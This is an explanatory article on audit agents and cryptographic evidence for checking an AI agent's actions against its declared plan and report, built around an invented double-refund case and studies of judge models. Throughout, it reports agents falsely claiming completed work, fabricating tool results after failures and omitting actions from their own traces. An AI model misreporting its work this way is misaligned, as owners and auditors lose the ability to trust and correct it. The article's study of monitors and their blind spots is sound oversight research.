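# Audit agents that check an AI agent's actions against its stated plan, and the role of cryptographic evidence

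## Audit agents, plans and evidence

An audit agent is a program that compares an AI agent's stated plan, its actions and its later report of them, and flags any differences. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands, send messages and make payments. It chooses each step based on the result of the last. The audit agent may also be a language model, or it may be a simple set of rules, such as a list of tools that must never appear in the record. The term comes from *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), which describes a design in which several small checkers watch a log of signed action records and compare it with a written statement of what the agent may do.

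An audit agent usually reads a record of an action rather than watching the action itself, so its verdict can be no more reliable than that record. The record may come from the audited agent, the company that runs it, or an outside service it called. The field is young, and much of its literature consists of preprint proposals, often by a single author. There are fewer measurements, and most concern coding agents.

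### The parties

The owner is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator runs the agent's software and hardware. These can be the same company, but when a shop rents a customer-service agent from a software firm, the shop is the owner and the firm is the operator. A service is any outside system that the agent calls, such as a payment provider or a mail server. The auditor runs the audit agent and relies on its verdict, and can be the owner, the operator or a third party.

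An agent's owner and operator may want different things from the record of its actions. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), which proposes receipts signed by the service the agent called, assumes the worst case, in which the operator rewrites the agent's traces before the owner sees them. A milder version of the problem arises when the operator is honest but the agent is faulty, because the code that misbehaved may also have written the trace.

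### Why a second reader

Many people who hand a task to an agent read little more than its final message. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the agent's work these messages report. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and matched the claims in each final message to the log of tool calls, which the surrounding software writes, rather than the agent. In the 5,115 sessions where this was possible, the average message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

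Some of this incompleteness is unavoidable, because a summary has to be shorter than the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Readers also cannot treat an incomplete message as a warning sign. Where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the messages were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete than elsewhere.

False claims are more serious than omissions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models up to five file-review jobs each, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Every job fit within the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. Still, agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of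 1,140 runs. The final response was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in just over half of the incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in a further 27.5%.

In their prompts, the researchers asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews and did not pressure them to conceal anything. When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. These rates may not hold for agents doing other kinds of work, such as booking travel or paying invoices.

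Users also report this problem outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, classifies 679 reports (10.3%) as cases in which agents misstated their own actions. It paraphrases one user who found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files but had reported that it had. People write about failures more readily than about successes, so this share of complaints can't be used as a failure rate for agents in general.

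A person could in principle read the whole log, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, as one would expect at 59 actions a session. A program can read every entry every time, but it can also accept too many claims. When they had a language model judge whether the log supported a claim, it accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a human coder with the same logs accepted 36%. A program that audits logs is useful only if someone has checked its accuracy, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

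### Three comparisons

Checking whether an agent "did what it said" loosely describes three separate comparisons. An auditor compares the agent's actions with what it said before acting, with what it said after finishing and, usually, with rules its deployer has set.

Comparing the plan with the actions shows whether the agent took the steps it declared. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a rule-based verifier that matches declared steps to executed actions. A run passes only if every step the verifier can score appears in the declared order.

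A test that fails every departure from the plan would fail a lot of ordinary work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, and that how far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether a developer later had to correct the code. For example, an agent that opens a file and finds a planned change already in place should skip that step. The auditor should therefore try to explain departures from the plan, many of which will turn out to be harmless.

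An agent's plan can be hard to identify. Some coding agents keep a structured task list and also announce their next steps in prose. In the 535 sessions with both, the two agreed poorly, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The task list tends to come early and follow the user's request, while the prose comes later and follows the code. An auditor that has only one of them, or lacks the later revisions, will report divergences that it would not report if it had the full record.

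Comparing the claims with the actions shows whether the agent did what it reported. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich labelled by hand, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files for text and never running a test. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), but the commands in its log only inspected existing work. These cases are easier to check because a named action either appears in the log or does not. Almost a third of the claims in the collection were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. For those, the auditor has to look for an action that verified the outcome, and often there is none.

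The intent specification is the deployer's written statement of what the agent may and may not do. Comparing it with the agent's actions shows whether the agent stayed within those rules. In Gupta's version, it holds the task's goals, the forbidden actions, the rules of the domain and the thresholds that call for extra scrutiny. The agent writes the plan but not the specification. An agent can break the specification while following its plan exactly, if the plan contained a forbidden step, and it can also abandon its plan without breaking any rule.

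*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows for three results from this comparison: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. For example, if a rule requires a user's approval before the agent uses a certain tool, but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent obeyed, however many events it contains.

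An auditor needs a record of the agent's actions, because a match between the final report and the plan is weak evidence of what happened in between. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when an agent had followed its plan, the order of steps in its report tracked the log. The further execution had strayed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan, and in the sessions that strayed furthest, the report was closer to the abandoned plan than to what the agent had done. Their measure is coarse, since most reports contain only a handful of claims, and they do not infer any intent to deceive.

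### Agreement and authenticity

Structural verification compares plans, claims and traces with one another to find divergence, without proof that the trace is authentic. A trace is the record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results, whoever wrote it. A check against an intent specification works the same way, with the deployer's rules as one of the documents compared. If one faulty program wrote all the records, they may agree with one another even though they are all wrong.

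A cryptographic attestation is a signed statement that lets an auditor confirm who made a record and that nobody has altered it since. The auditor can do this without understanding the record's content.

The wording of this contrast comes from Figuera, who calls the verification in Gupta's design "structural rather than cryptographic". That is only partly fair, because Gupta's audit agents read signed receipts. The label fits the agents' reading and comparing, but not the underlying log. One system can use both methods, so it is useful to ask which of the two questions each component helps to answer.

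Neither method shows whether the action was right. Nian and colleagues describe a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, and the recipient then reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. If the agent had planned that email, reported it truthfully and left a signed record, the records would match and the signature would be valid, but the disclosure would still be wrong. Checking the action against the intent specification comes closer, but it shows only whether the action fits rules that someone wrote in advance, and those rules may be wrong or may not cover the case.

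Nian and colleagues make this separation in their account of an audit. An auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They grade the protection of the evidence from none, through append-only logs and logs whose entries are linked by hashes, to signed records. Even strong protection doesn't answer the other four questions, though weak protection makes any answers to them less reliable.

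### Hashes, keys and trust boundaries

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from any data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a modern formula, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share a hash. An auditor who saved a file's hash can therefore tell later whether the file has changed. The auditor can't tell from the hash alone who made the file, since anyone can compute a hash, and a person who alters a record can compute a new hash to go with it.

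A shared-key code closes part of that gap. The usual form is the HMAC. *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a hash function combined with a secret key that the parties share. Only a holder of the key can produce a valid code, so a valid code shows that the record came from a holder and has not changed since. But checking the code requires the same key as making it, so if an operator and an auditor both hold the key, either could have produced the record, and an outsider cannot tell which one did.

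In a public-key signature, the signer uses a private key to sign, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that the information has not changed since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use a signature as evidence to a third party, because the signer cannot easily disown it later. This matters if the owner and operator end up in a dispute. However, a signature only ties a record to a key. It doesn't show that the record is true, because whoever controls the private key can sign a false statement.

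The auditor must therefore know which side of a trust boundary a key is on. According to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, data crosses a trust boundary when components with differing degrees of trust share it. The SEI adds that whoever deploys the system must decide how far to trust a component, because software cannot. For an agent's records, the useful boundary encloses everyone who could forge or alter a record before the auditor reads it. The agent, its runtime and any logging software on the operator's machines fall inside one such boundary. A payment provider normally falls outside it, since it has its own staff and servers. An audit agent that the operator hosts is also inside, so an owner who distrusts the operator has reason to distrust that audit agent's verdicts too.

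### An example: the double refund

In an invented example, a customer returns a 40-euro kettle to an online shop. The shop (the owner) uses an agent that a software firm (the operator) runs on its servers. The shop's intent specification allows one refund per order, up to the price paid. The agent states a plan of four steps: read the order, check the refund policy in a local file, refund 40 euros through a payment service and email the customer.

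The agent reads the order but never opens the policy file. It sends the refund request to the payment service twice, and the service pays both times. It then emails the customer. In this case the agent writes its own trace, and it leaves out the second refund. In its final message, it tells the shop that everything went to plan.

| Planned step | What happened | Agent's own trace | Final message |
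|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order | Done | One entry | Done as planned |
| Check the refund policy in a local file | Skipped | No entry | Done as planned |
| Refund 40 euros | Done twice, 80 euros in all | One entry, 40 euros | Done as planned |
| Email the customer | Done | One entry | Done as planned |

The customer has received an 80-euro refund, and nobody knows whether the policy allowed it. The auditor starts with the plan, the agent's trace, the final message and the intent specification. The payment service and the mail server also keep records, which the auditor has not yet seen.

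## How an audit agent compares a plan with a record of actions

An audit agent extracts the plan and its revisions, splits them into steps, matches the steps to entries in the trace, labels each one and scores the run. In the refund example, the audited agent's own trace left out the second refund, and comparing a plan with a record cannot reveal an action missing from the record. This section assumes that the trace is accurate and lists both refunds.

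The verifier in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compares the plan with the record of actions by following fixed rules. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a language model the whole trace and written instructions. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

### Extracting the plan

The judge's instructions tell it to look for sections labelled as a plan, and to treat the first as the initial plan and any later ones as revisions. If no section has that label, the judge may infer the plan from the agent's written reasoning or from a to-do list. If that fails too, it must answer that it cannot find a plan. It may not use the agent's actions to fill gaps in the plan. A plan reconstructed from the actions would match them whatever the agent had done.

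Plans also contain text that no log entry could confirm, such as a remark about why an approach makes sense. The rule-based verifier removes such text and marks any step without an executable action as unscorable. It reports runs with nothing to score separately, not as passes or failures. When a plan has goals and sub-goals, the steps at the lowest level are the checkable ones. For the goal "acquire the pepper shaker", the checkable steps are to go to the countertop and take the pepper shaker.

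An auditor can check more when the plan is specific. The shop's agent declared that it would refund 40 euros through a payment service, which gives the auditor an action, an amount and a service to look for. If the agent had written "resolve the customer's request", almost any actions would have fitted the plan.

### Matching steps to actions

The rule-based verifier compares the type and target of each action, using rules that the researchers wrote separately for each test environment. In one simulated household task, an agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It visited two countertops before finding the mug. The log calls the sink "sinkbasin 1" and records the last step as "move" rather than "put", so the verifier has to match these terms to the ones in the plan. It ignores the extra countertop visit because it allows additional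 actions between planned ones.

Matching is harder when the entries must follow the planned order. A simple matcher takes the planned steps in turn and gives each one the next entry that fits. If an agent carries out all four planned steps but leaves the second until last, this matcher pairs step two with the final entry, has no entries left for steps three and four, and reports both as missing. The verifier instead uses dynamic programming, which compares whole assignments and keeps the best one that follows the planned order. It would match steps one, three and four and leave only step two out of place.

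The auditor can then apply five labels. A step is done if an entry matches it and skipped if none does. It is altered if the action fits but a detail differs, such as a refund of 50 euros instead of 40. It is reordered if it happened out of order. An action that fits no step is unplanned.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, turned similar labels into numbers. They examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under several versions of a plan. The standard version had four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They calculated three fractions for each run:

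- **Phase compliance** is the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
- **Order compliance** is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Phase fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent does other kinds of work.

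The overall score is the cube root of their product. In one run, the agent first reproduced the bug at step 1, navigated at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. All four phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. The plan put navigation before reproduction, so in planned order the first appearances are at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence contains three of these four numbers, such as 1, 8 and 10, so order compliance is 3/4.

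Sorting single actions into four broad phases is easy. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed with the program's with a kappa of 0.99, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

People agree much less about whether a whole run kept to its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, two people judged 100 household runs and gave the same answer on 71, a kappa of only 0.35. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other, so its agreement with each person was about as low as their agreement with each other.

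One published run shows how such disagreements can arise. The agent planned to fetch a pillow, put it on the sofa and then fetch a second pillow. Its log shows it trying to take both pillows from an armchair, placing the first on the sofa and then going back to the armchair for the second. Readers could disagree about whether the agent followed the plan after a false start or departed from it. An accuracy figure for a plan auditor therefore depends partly on who labelled the runs and what they were told to count as a departure.

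### The refund example

With an honest trace, the comparison looks like this:

| Planned step | Entry in the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order | Order read | Done |
| Check the refund policy in a local file | None | Skipped |
| Refund 40 euros | Refund of 40 euros | Done |
| None | Refund of 40 euros | Unplanned |
| Email the customer | Email sent | Done |

The formulas from Liu and colleagues give this run a surprisingly high overall score of about 0.83. If each planned step counts as a phase, three of the four phases appear, in the right order, so phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.75. Phase fidelity is 1 because the second refund is the same kind of action as the first. If the agent had also read the policy file, it would have scored a perfect 1 despite refunding the customer twice. The rule-based verifier would have passed that run too, since it allows extra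 actions.

Neither method was built for payments. Both ignore repetition, which makes sense for a coding agent because running the same test twice does no harm. An auditor of payments needs an extra rule that checks how many times each action occurs. The plan has one refund, so the trace should have one. This rule catches the second refund without using the shop's intent specification, which that refund also violates.

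### Replanning and deviation

Suppose instead that the agent had tried to open the policy file and found it missing. It then wrote a revised plan to ask a member of staff, and followed it. It still skipped a step of the original plan, but the auditor should compare its later actions with the revised one. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* instructs its judge to apply whichever plan was active at the time and not to penalise the agent for steps that a valid revision replaced.

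Jia and colleagues use a stricter judge, which scores plan adherence from 0 to 3. To score a 3, an agent must explain any departure from its plan, the departure must have an external and unforeseen cause, and the agent must follow any revised plan exactly. A skipped step counts as a failure even if the final answer is complete and correct. So not reading the policy file counts against the shop's agent, even if the policy allowed the refund.

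An agent that can revise its plan freely can make the plan fit any action, so the auditor has to examine the revisions as well. In this design, a separate judge of plan quality reads the errors and tool results that came before the revision, identifies what triggered it, and assesses whether the new plan deals with the problem. One fault listed in the judge's instructions is a revised plan identical to the original, written after two of the original's steps had already failed.

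The auditor also needs to know when the agent wrote each version of its plan, so a copy of the latest version is not enough. If the trace shows an error, then a new plan, then actions that follow that plan, the agent replanned. If the new plan appears only after the actions it covers, the actions were deviations and the new plan is an after-the-fact justification.

### Fixed rules and judges

Fixed rules are better than an AI judge at checking anything an auditor can count or look up. They give the same answer every time, and a persuasive explanation in the trace does not change the result. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judge reliability, notes that a judge can overlook a call to a tool that does not exist or a wrong value passed to a real one. A program can find the first error by checking the tool's name against a list of real tools, and the second by comparing the value with the plan,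 if the plan states it.

Rules are worse at interpreting what a plan means. If the agent plans to "let the customer know" and then posts in a chat window, a rule that checks for an email will report that the step was skipped. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), an earlier study of web agents found that, compared with expert labels, judges overestimated how often agents succeeded and rule-based evaluators underestimated it.

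The two tend to err in opposite directions, so it makes sense to combine them. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that uses exact matching for categories, tolerances for numbers and a judge where the comparison depends on meaning. The framework compares the agent with an expected plan that comes with the test, rather than with the agent's own plan, so it would need changes before it could audit live work.

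In the refund example, rules can check the amount, the number of refunds and the order of the steps. A judge can read the payment service's reply to the first request. If that reply was a timeout, the second request was a careless retry, but if it was a confirmation, the agent had no apparent reason to pay again.

### The Agent GPA results

The most detailed test of a plan-adherence judge comes from Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snowflake. Their framework, Agent GPA (for goal, plan and action), first appeared in October 2025, and a revised version followed in March 2026. It divides the audit among seven metrics:

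| Metric | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|
| Goal fulfilment | Whether the result satisfies the user's goal |
| Plan quality | Whether the plan suits the goal and the available tools |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent chose the best tool for each subtask |
| Plan adherence | Whether the actions follow the plan and its revisions |
| Tool calling | Whether the inputs were valid and the agent read the outputs correctly |
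| Logical consistency | Whether each step rests on earlier information and instructions |
| Execution efficiency | Whether the agent wasted steps or resources |

The researchers tested six of these (all but goal fulfilment) on traces from TRAIL, a 2025 collection in which experts had marked the errors in 148 agent runs. The main test used 59 traces, containing 281 marked errors, from a research agent that searches the web and reads documents. The judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. Three people checked whether each judge had found each error and located it correctly in the trace.

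Together, the six specialised judges caught 267 of the 281 errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). The best single judge, which looked for every kind of error at once, caught 154 and located 138. It was given a description of how the agent worked. Without that description, it caught almost as many errors but located only 87. The specialised judges missed mostly minor errors, and their reported rates imply that they caught all 129 errors that the experts had rated high-impact.

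This is strong evidence for dividing the work, but the 95% needs careful interpretation. It counts an error as caught if any of the six judges flagged it, and the researchers don't report a matching false-alarm rate for the six together. The figure also depends on how lenient the checker is. When the researchers replaced the human checkers with a language model for later tests, the share of tool-calling errors counted as caught fell from 96.9% to 78.6%, with the same prompts.

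The plan-adherence judge caught 89.2% of real plan-adherence errors (its recall), but the human labels supported only 52.3% of its flags (its precision). Over five runs on the same traces, its scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.827, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their correlation with human scores was 0.917.

The high correlation is for the judge's overall score on a trace, so the judge can tell a run that largely followed its plan from one that largely ignored it. Its precision on individual errors is low, and only about half of the plan-adherence errors it flags are real. Agreement across the judge's five runs does not change this, since it can make the same mistake each time.

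The test conditions were also favourable. The agents labelled their plans, and the search agent wrote a new one after at most four tool calls, so the judge had only short stretches to compare. Many agents do not produce plans like these. The other two datasets, one of coding runs and one from Snowflake's own data agent, exposed no explicit plan, so the researchers could not judge plan adherence in them. An owner who wants this kind of audit has to choose or configure an agent that writes its plan into the trace.

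### How many flags are false

Human annotators had classed 65 of the 281 errors as failures of plan adherence. A recall of 0.892 means that the judge caught about 58 of these and missed about 7. Those 58 made up 52.3% of its flags, so it raised about 111 flags in total. The other 53 or so fell on the 216 errors that the annotators had put in other classes, which gives a false-alarm rate of roughly 25%.

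Plan failures were common in this test, at 23% of the items. In a reliable agent they should be rarer, and then false flags outnumber true ones even if the judge is no worse. If *p* is the share of items that really are deviations, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are true is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With *r* at 0.892 and *f* at 53/216, 1,000 items would give:

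| Real deviations | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, as in the test | 206 | 189 | 52% |
| 10% | 89 | 221 | 29% |
| 2% | 18 | 240 | 7% |

At a deviation rate of 2%, a reviewer would open about 14 flags for each real deviation. The judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 25% to below 2% for half the flags to be correct.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The 216 other items were all errors of some kind, and a judge may raise fewer flags on steps where nothing went wrong. Jia and colleagues say that the expert annotations are incomplete and that their judges sometimes found real errors the experts had missed, which would make the true precision higher. This test doesn't measure how often the judge flags a clean run, which an owner would need to know before relying on it.

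A shop can reduce the problem by acting only on flags for high-impact errors, where the same judge's precision was 0.750, compared with 0.256 for medium-impact errors. A rule that sends only skipped checks and unplanned payments to a person would raise far fewer alarms than one that reports every departure from the plan.

### Other tests of trace judges

When TRAIL appeared in 2025, the strongest language models reached only 11% accuracy on it. That figure is now out of date, and it is not comparable with Agent GPA's 95%. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), TRAIL's strictest measure counts a reported error only if both its location and its category match the expert's. Many of the traces were also too long for the models to read whole. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by removing repeated messages before judging.

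Researchers now have much more material to test judges on. *CodeTracer* (2026) uses 4,354 coding runs with labels on individual steps, about thirty times as many runs as TRAIL. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces a benchmark of long runs that failed naturally, in which people have verified where the first mistake occurred. The paper describes the benchmark as the first to combine these features. It says existing tests graded only final outcomes, so they did not show whether a judge can find where a long run went wrong.

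*Catching One in Five* (2026), which deals with agents that handle live transactions, argues that research has paid less attention to the errors judges miss than to how well they rank outputs. It cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer of the real errors in model responses than people did. The shop loses money when a judge misses a double refund, and it gains little from a judge's skill at ranking two good conversations.

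*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so an auditor cannot in general assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another. It recommends that people check a random sample of the runs, chosen with known probabilities. The paper has yet to test its full protocol on real agent evaluations, but this advice is sound without that test. The 0.523 and 0.892 come from one research agent and one judge, so the owner of a refund agent should measure both again on refunds.

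### Whether the plan drives the agent

A more basic objection is that the plan is a language model's self-report, which may have little influence on the model's actions. A match between the plan and the actions would then show only that two outputs of the same model agree.

Liu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this worry. In their experiments, the software around the agent supplied the plan, so the researchers could remove it. When they did, the agents still followed much of it. Most runs with the model Devstral-small went through the plan's four phases, with some other work in between, and GPT-5 mini went through only some of them. The researchers think the models had absorbed the workflow in training. An auditor who compared those runs with the standard plan would have found a good match, even though the agents had never received that plan.

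A plan can also influence an agent that does not follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the standard plan less than the other models did, yet its success rate dropped substantially without the plan. Its results are weak evidence, because formatting errors ended hundreds of its runs under some of the altered plans, but DeepSeek-V3 also often skipped phases and did worse without the plan. So whether an agent's actions match the plan is poor evidence of whether the plan guided it.

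Agents also often fail to follow plans they write for themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, the model wrote a plan, which stayed in the prompt while the agent chose its actions one at a time. Across household, web and coding tasks, agents kept to the declared order in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. (The paper's abstract gives 22–45%, which omits the lowest result.) On a second set of web tasks, they did so in 42–68% of runs. In the household tasks, agents followed longer plans less often, keeping to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. Writing a plan also raised the success rate on these tasks only slightly, from 44% to 48% for DeepSeek-V4.

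These experiments compare plans with actions and do not look inside the models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly reports that models' descriptions of their own traits, such as wordiness, differ from how they behave. It does not examine plans for a task, so it supports the objection only indirectly.

The best reply is that a plan can be a commitment even if it doesn't explain the agent's actions. If a builder quotes for two coats of paint and applies one, the customer has a complaint, whatever the builder was thinking when writing the quote. Similarly, the shop let its agent issue refunds on the understanding that it would check the policy first, and an auditor can establish that it didn't without explaining why. On this view, comparing the plan with the record shows whether the agent kept its commitment, but not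 its reasons for acting. A record of kept commitments is therefore weaker evidence of how the agent will act in a new situation than it would be if the plans were known to drive the actions.

Software can also enforce a declared plan by handing out its steps, so that the agent no longer decides what comes next. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested such programs. DeepSeek-V4's success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84% when a program handed out the parts of a hierarchical plan in order. It reached 92% when a program tried several plans and kept the best result, though that method also gets more attempts. The program records the order in which it hands out the steps, so the auditor no longer has to reconstruct it. The auditor still has to check that each step was completed. In the household tasks, the three models finished only 79–85% of the steps in their hierarchical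 plans within the allowed budget.

Holding an agent to a bad plan can also do harm. Liu and colleagues found that agents could perform worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. The agents also fixed some bugs only when they had no plan, because the standard plan told them to reproduce the bug first and they got stuck on faulty tests they had written to do so. For a refund agent, it is sensible to enforce the few steps that protect money, such as the policy check, and let the agent revise the rest as long as it records the revision.

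### Errors that the judge and the agent share

A judge and the agent it audits are often similar models, and they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on questions with known answers. When a judge's own answer was wrong, it marked other models correct for giving the same answer. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. If the shop's agent and the judge misread a refund policy in the same way, the judge will approve the refund.

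Judge models can also favour agents from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models rated simulated complaint handling, which is close to the shop's case, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that language-model judges' ratings of samples of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Response length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain the pattern. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens when a judge compares a plan with a log. If it does, a language-model auditor would be biased towards the agent's account in the very cases where that account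 is wrong.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* used a judge from another model family to score plans. This is an easy precaution, but it may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a different kind of judging model and found that their errors were still correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of the other model's confident errors.

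A second judge may add much less than it seems to, because it may miss the same errors as the first. The plan-adherence judge in Agent GPA missed 7 of 65 errors, or about 11%. A second judge that missed the same share independently would reduce that to about 1%, but one that missed the same errors would leave it at 11%. Human checks on a random sample would show which case is closer to the truth. Rules that count refunds and compare amounts do not depend on either model's judgement.

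## Recording actions independently of the agent

An agent that writes its own trace can leave out actions, as the shop's agent did with the second refund, or list actions that never happened. Several studies from 2026 checked agents' accounts of their work against databases, tool outputs and execution logs to measure how often those accounts were false.

### False claims of completed work

The closest match to the shop's case is a study of simulated customer service, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). It covers 9,876 conversations in which agents changed flights, issued refunds and handled similar requests. A program compared the final state of each system with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of these, the agent's closing message claimed success. One airline agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database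 had no record of it.

False claims appeared in about 6% of all conversations and 36% of failed ones. They appeared in 45–48% of failed airline and retail tasks but only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, but Advani cautions that the telecom result comes from one domain and 15 false claims. Across models, the share of failures with false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

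In a second set of tasks, agents reported their own success or failure in a status field. Of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani counted, agents reported success in 75.8%. That figure comes from older models and excludes runs that ended without a status and agents that always reported success.

Some agents report results from tools that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested thirteen models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shop tools, and found this in 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The true rates are probably higher, because the rule that counted these cases missed roughly a third of those a language-model judge flagged.

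The software around the model caused much of this. It ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same response contained a tool call that had not yet run. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model executed no tool. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% when it used its native calling format. An auditor who read only the model's text would have seen a tool call followed by a plausible result, while one who checked the execution log would have seen that the call never ran.

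### False answers after a tool fails

Agents also make things up when a tool runs but returns nothing useful. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced a tool fault in each of 2,100 runs. The agents ended 17.3% of these runs by stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

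The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned partial data that looked complete, the rate rose to 38.3%. One agent received half the rows from a truncated read and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When the system denied permission to read a file, the agents mostly failed without stating a false result.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value. Under a typical deployment prompt, 14.1% of the model's responses either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for declining. The rate was zero when the tool's reply carried an error status, and 45.3% when the reply carried a success status but had the value blanked out.

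The two studies disagree about openly reported errors. The agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested still fabricated answers in 13–15% of runs with timeouts or denied access. Kaynar and colleagues used multi-step tasks and different models, which may explain the difference. Both studies found that failed calls that look successful pose the greatest danger.

Sethi and colleagues also found that adding a sentence requiring the model to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded reduced the dishonest share from 14.1% to 0.87%. An operator has little reason not to add that sentence, but the declaration is still the agent's own report.

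Newer models may do better than these. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model as much less likely than any earlier Anthropic model to leave flawed code unreported. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and it concerns code rather than payments.

Reading the agent's account more carefully does not solve the problem. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. If a reviewer had time to check a tenth of the conversations, the best judge would have caught 13% of the false claims. A simple classifier based on word frequencies would have caught 72%, though half of its flags would have been false alarms. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success, and the best result came from a judge that did not see the closing message.

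Checking answers against tool output worked better than asking a language model to judge them. Kaynar and colleagues first had a language model reject answers that it thought the agent had invented, but it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. They then used code to check whether the main values in an answer appeared in any tool output, and to recompute totals. Together with a stronger model that corrected the agent as it worked, these checks reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. The code could not catch the 32,000-dollar total, because it was the correct sum of the rows that the agent had received. To catch that error, an auditor would also have to know that rows were missing.

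### Comparing an agent's text with its tool calls

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that compares an agent's replies with its tool calls. It starts from the agent's card, a document that declares the agent's skills to other software. For a weather agent, AgentTrust generates requests that fit the card (the weather in Paris), requests that clearly don't (scheduling a meeting) and near misses (how much snow Boston had last winter). A language model scores each reply, and AgentTrust looks up the tool calls in a trace.

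The trace matters most when the reply looks perfect. In one of Red Hat's examples, an agent is asked for something outside its skills and replies that it can only help with the weather. A judge that reads this refusal gives it a high score, but the trace shows that the agent called tools missing from its card before refusing. AgentTrust then sets the agent's entire trust score to zero, because an agent that uses undeclared tools once cannot be relied on elsewhere.

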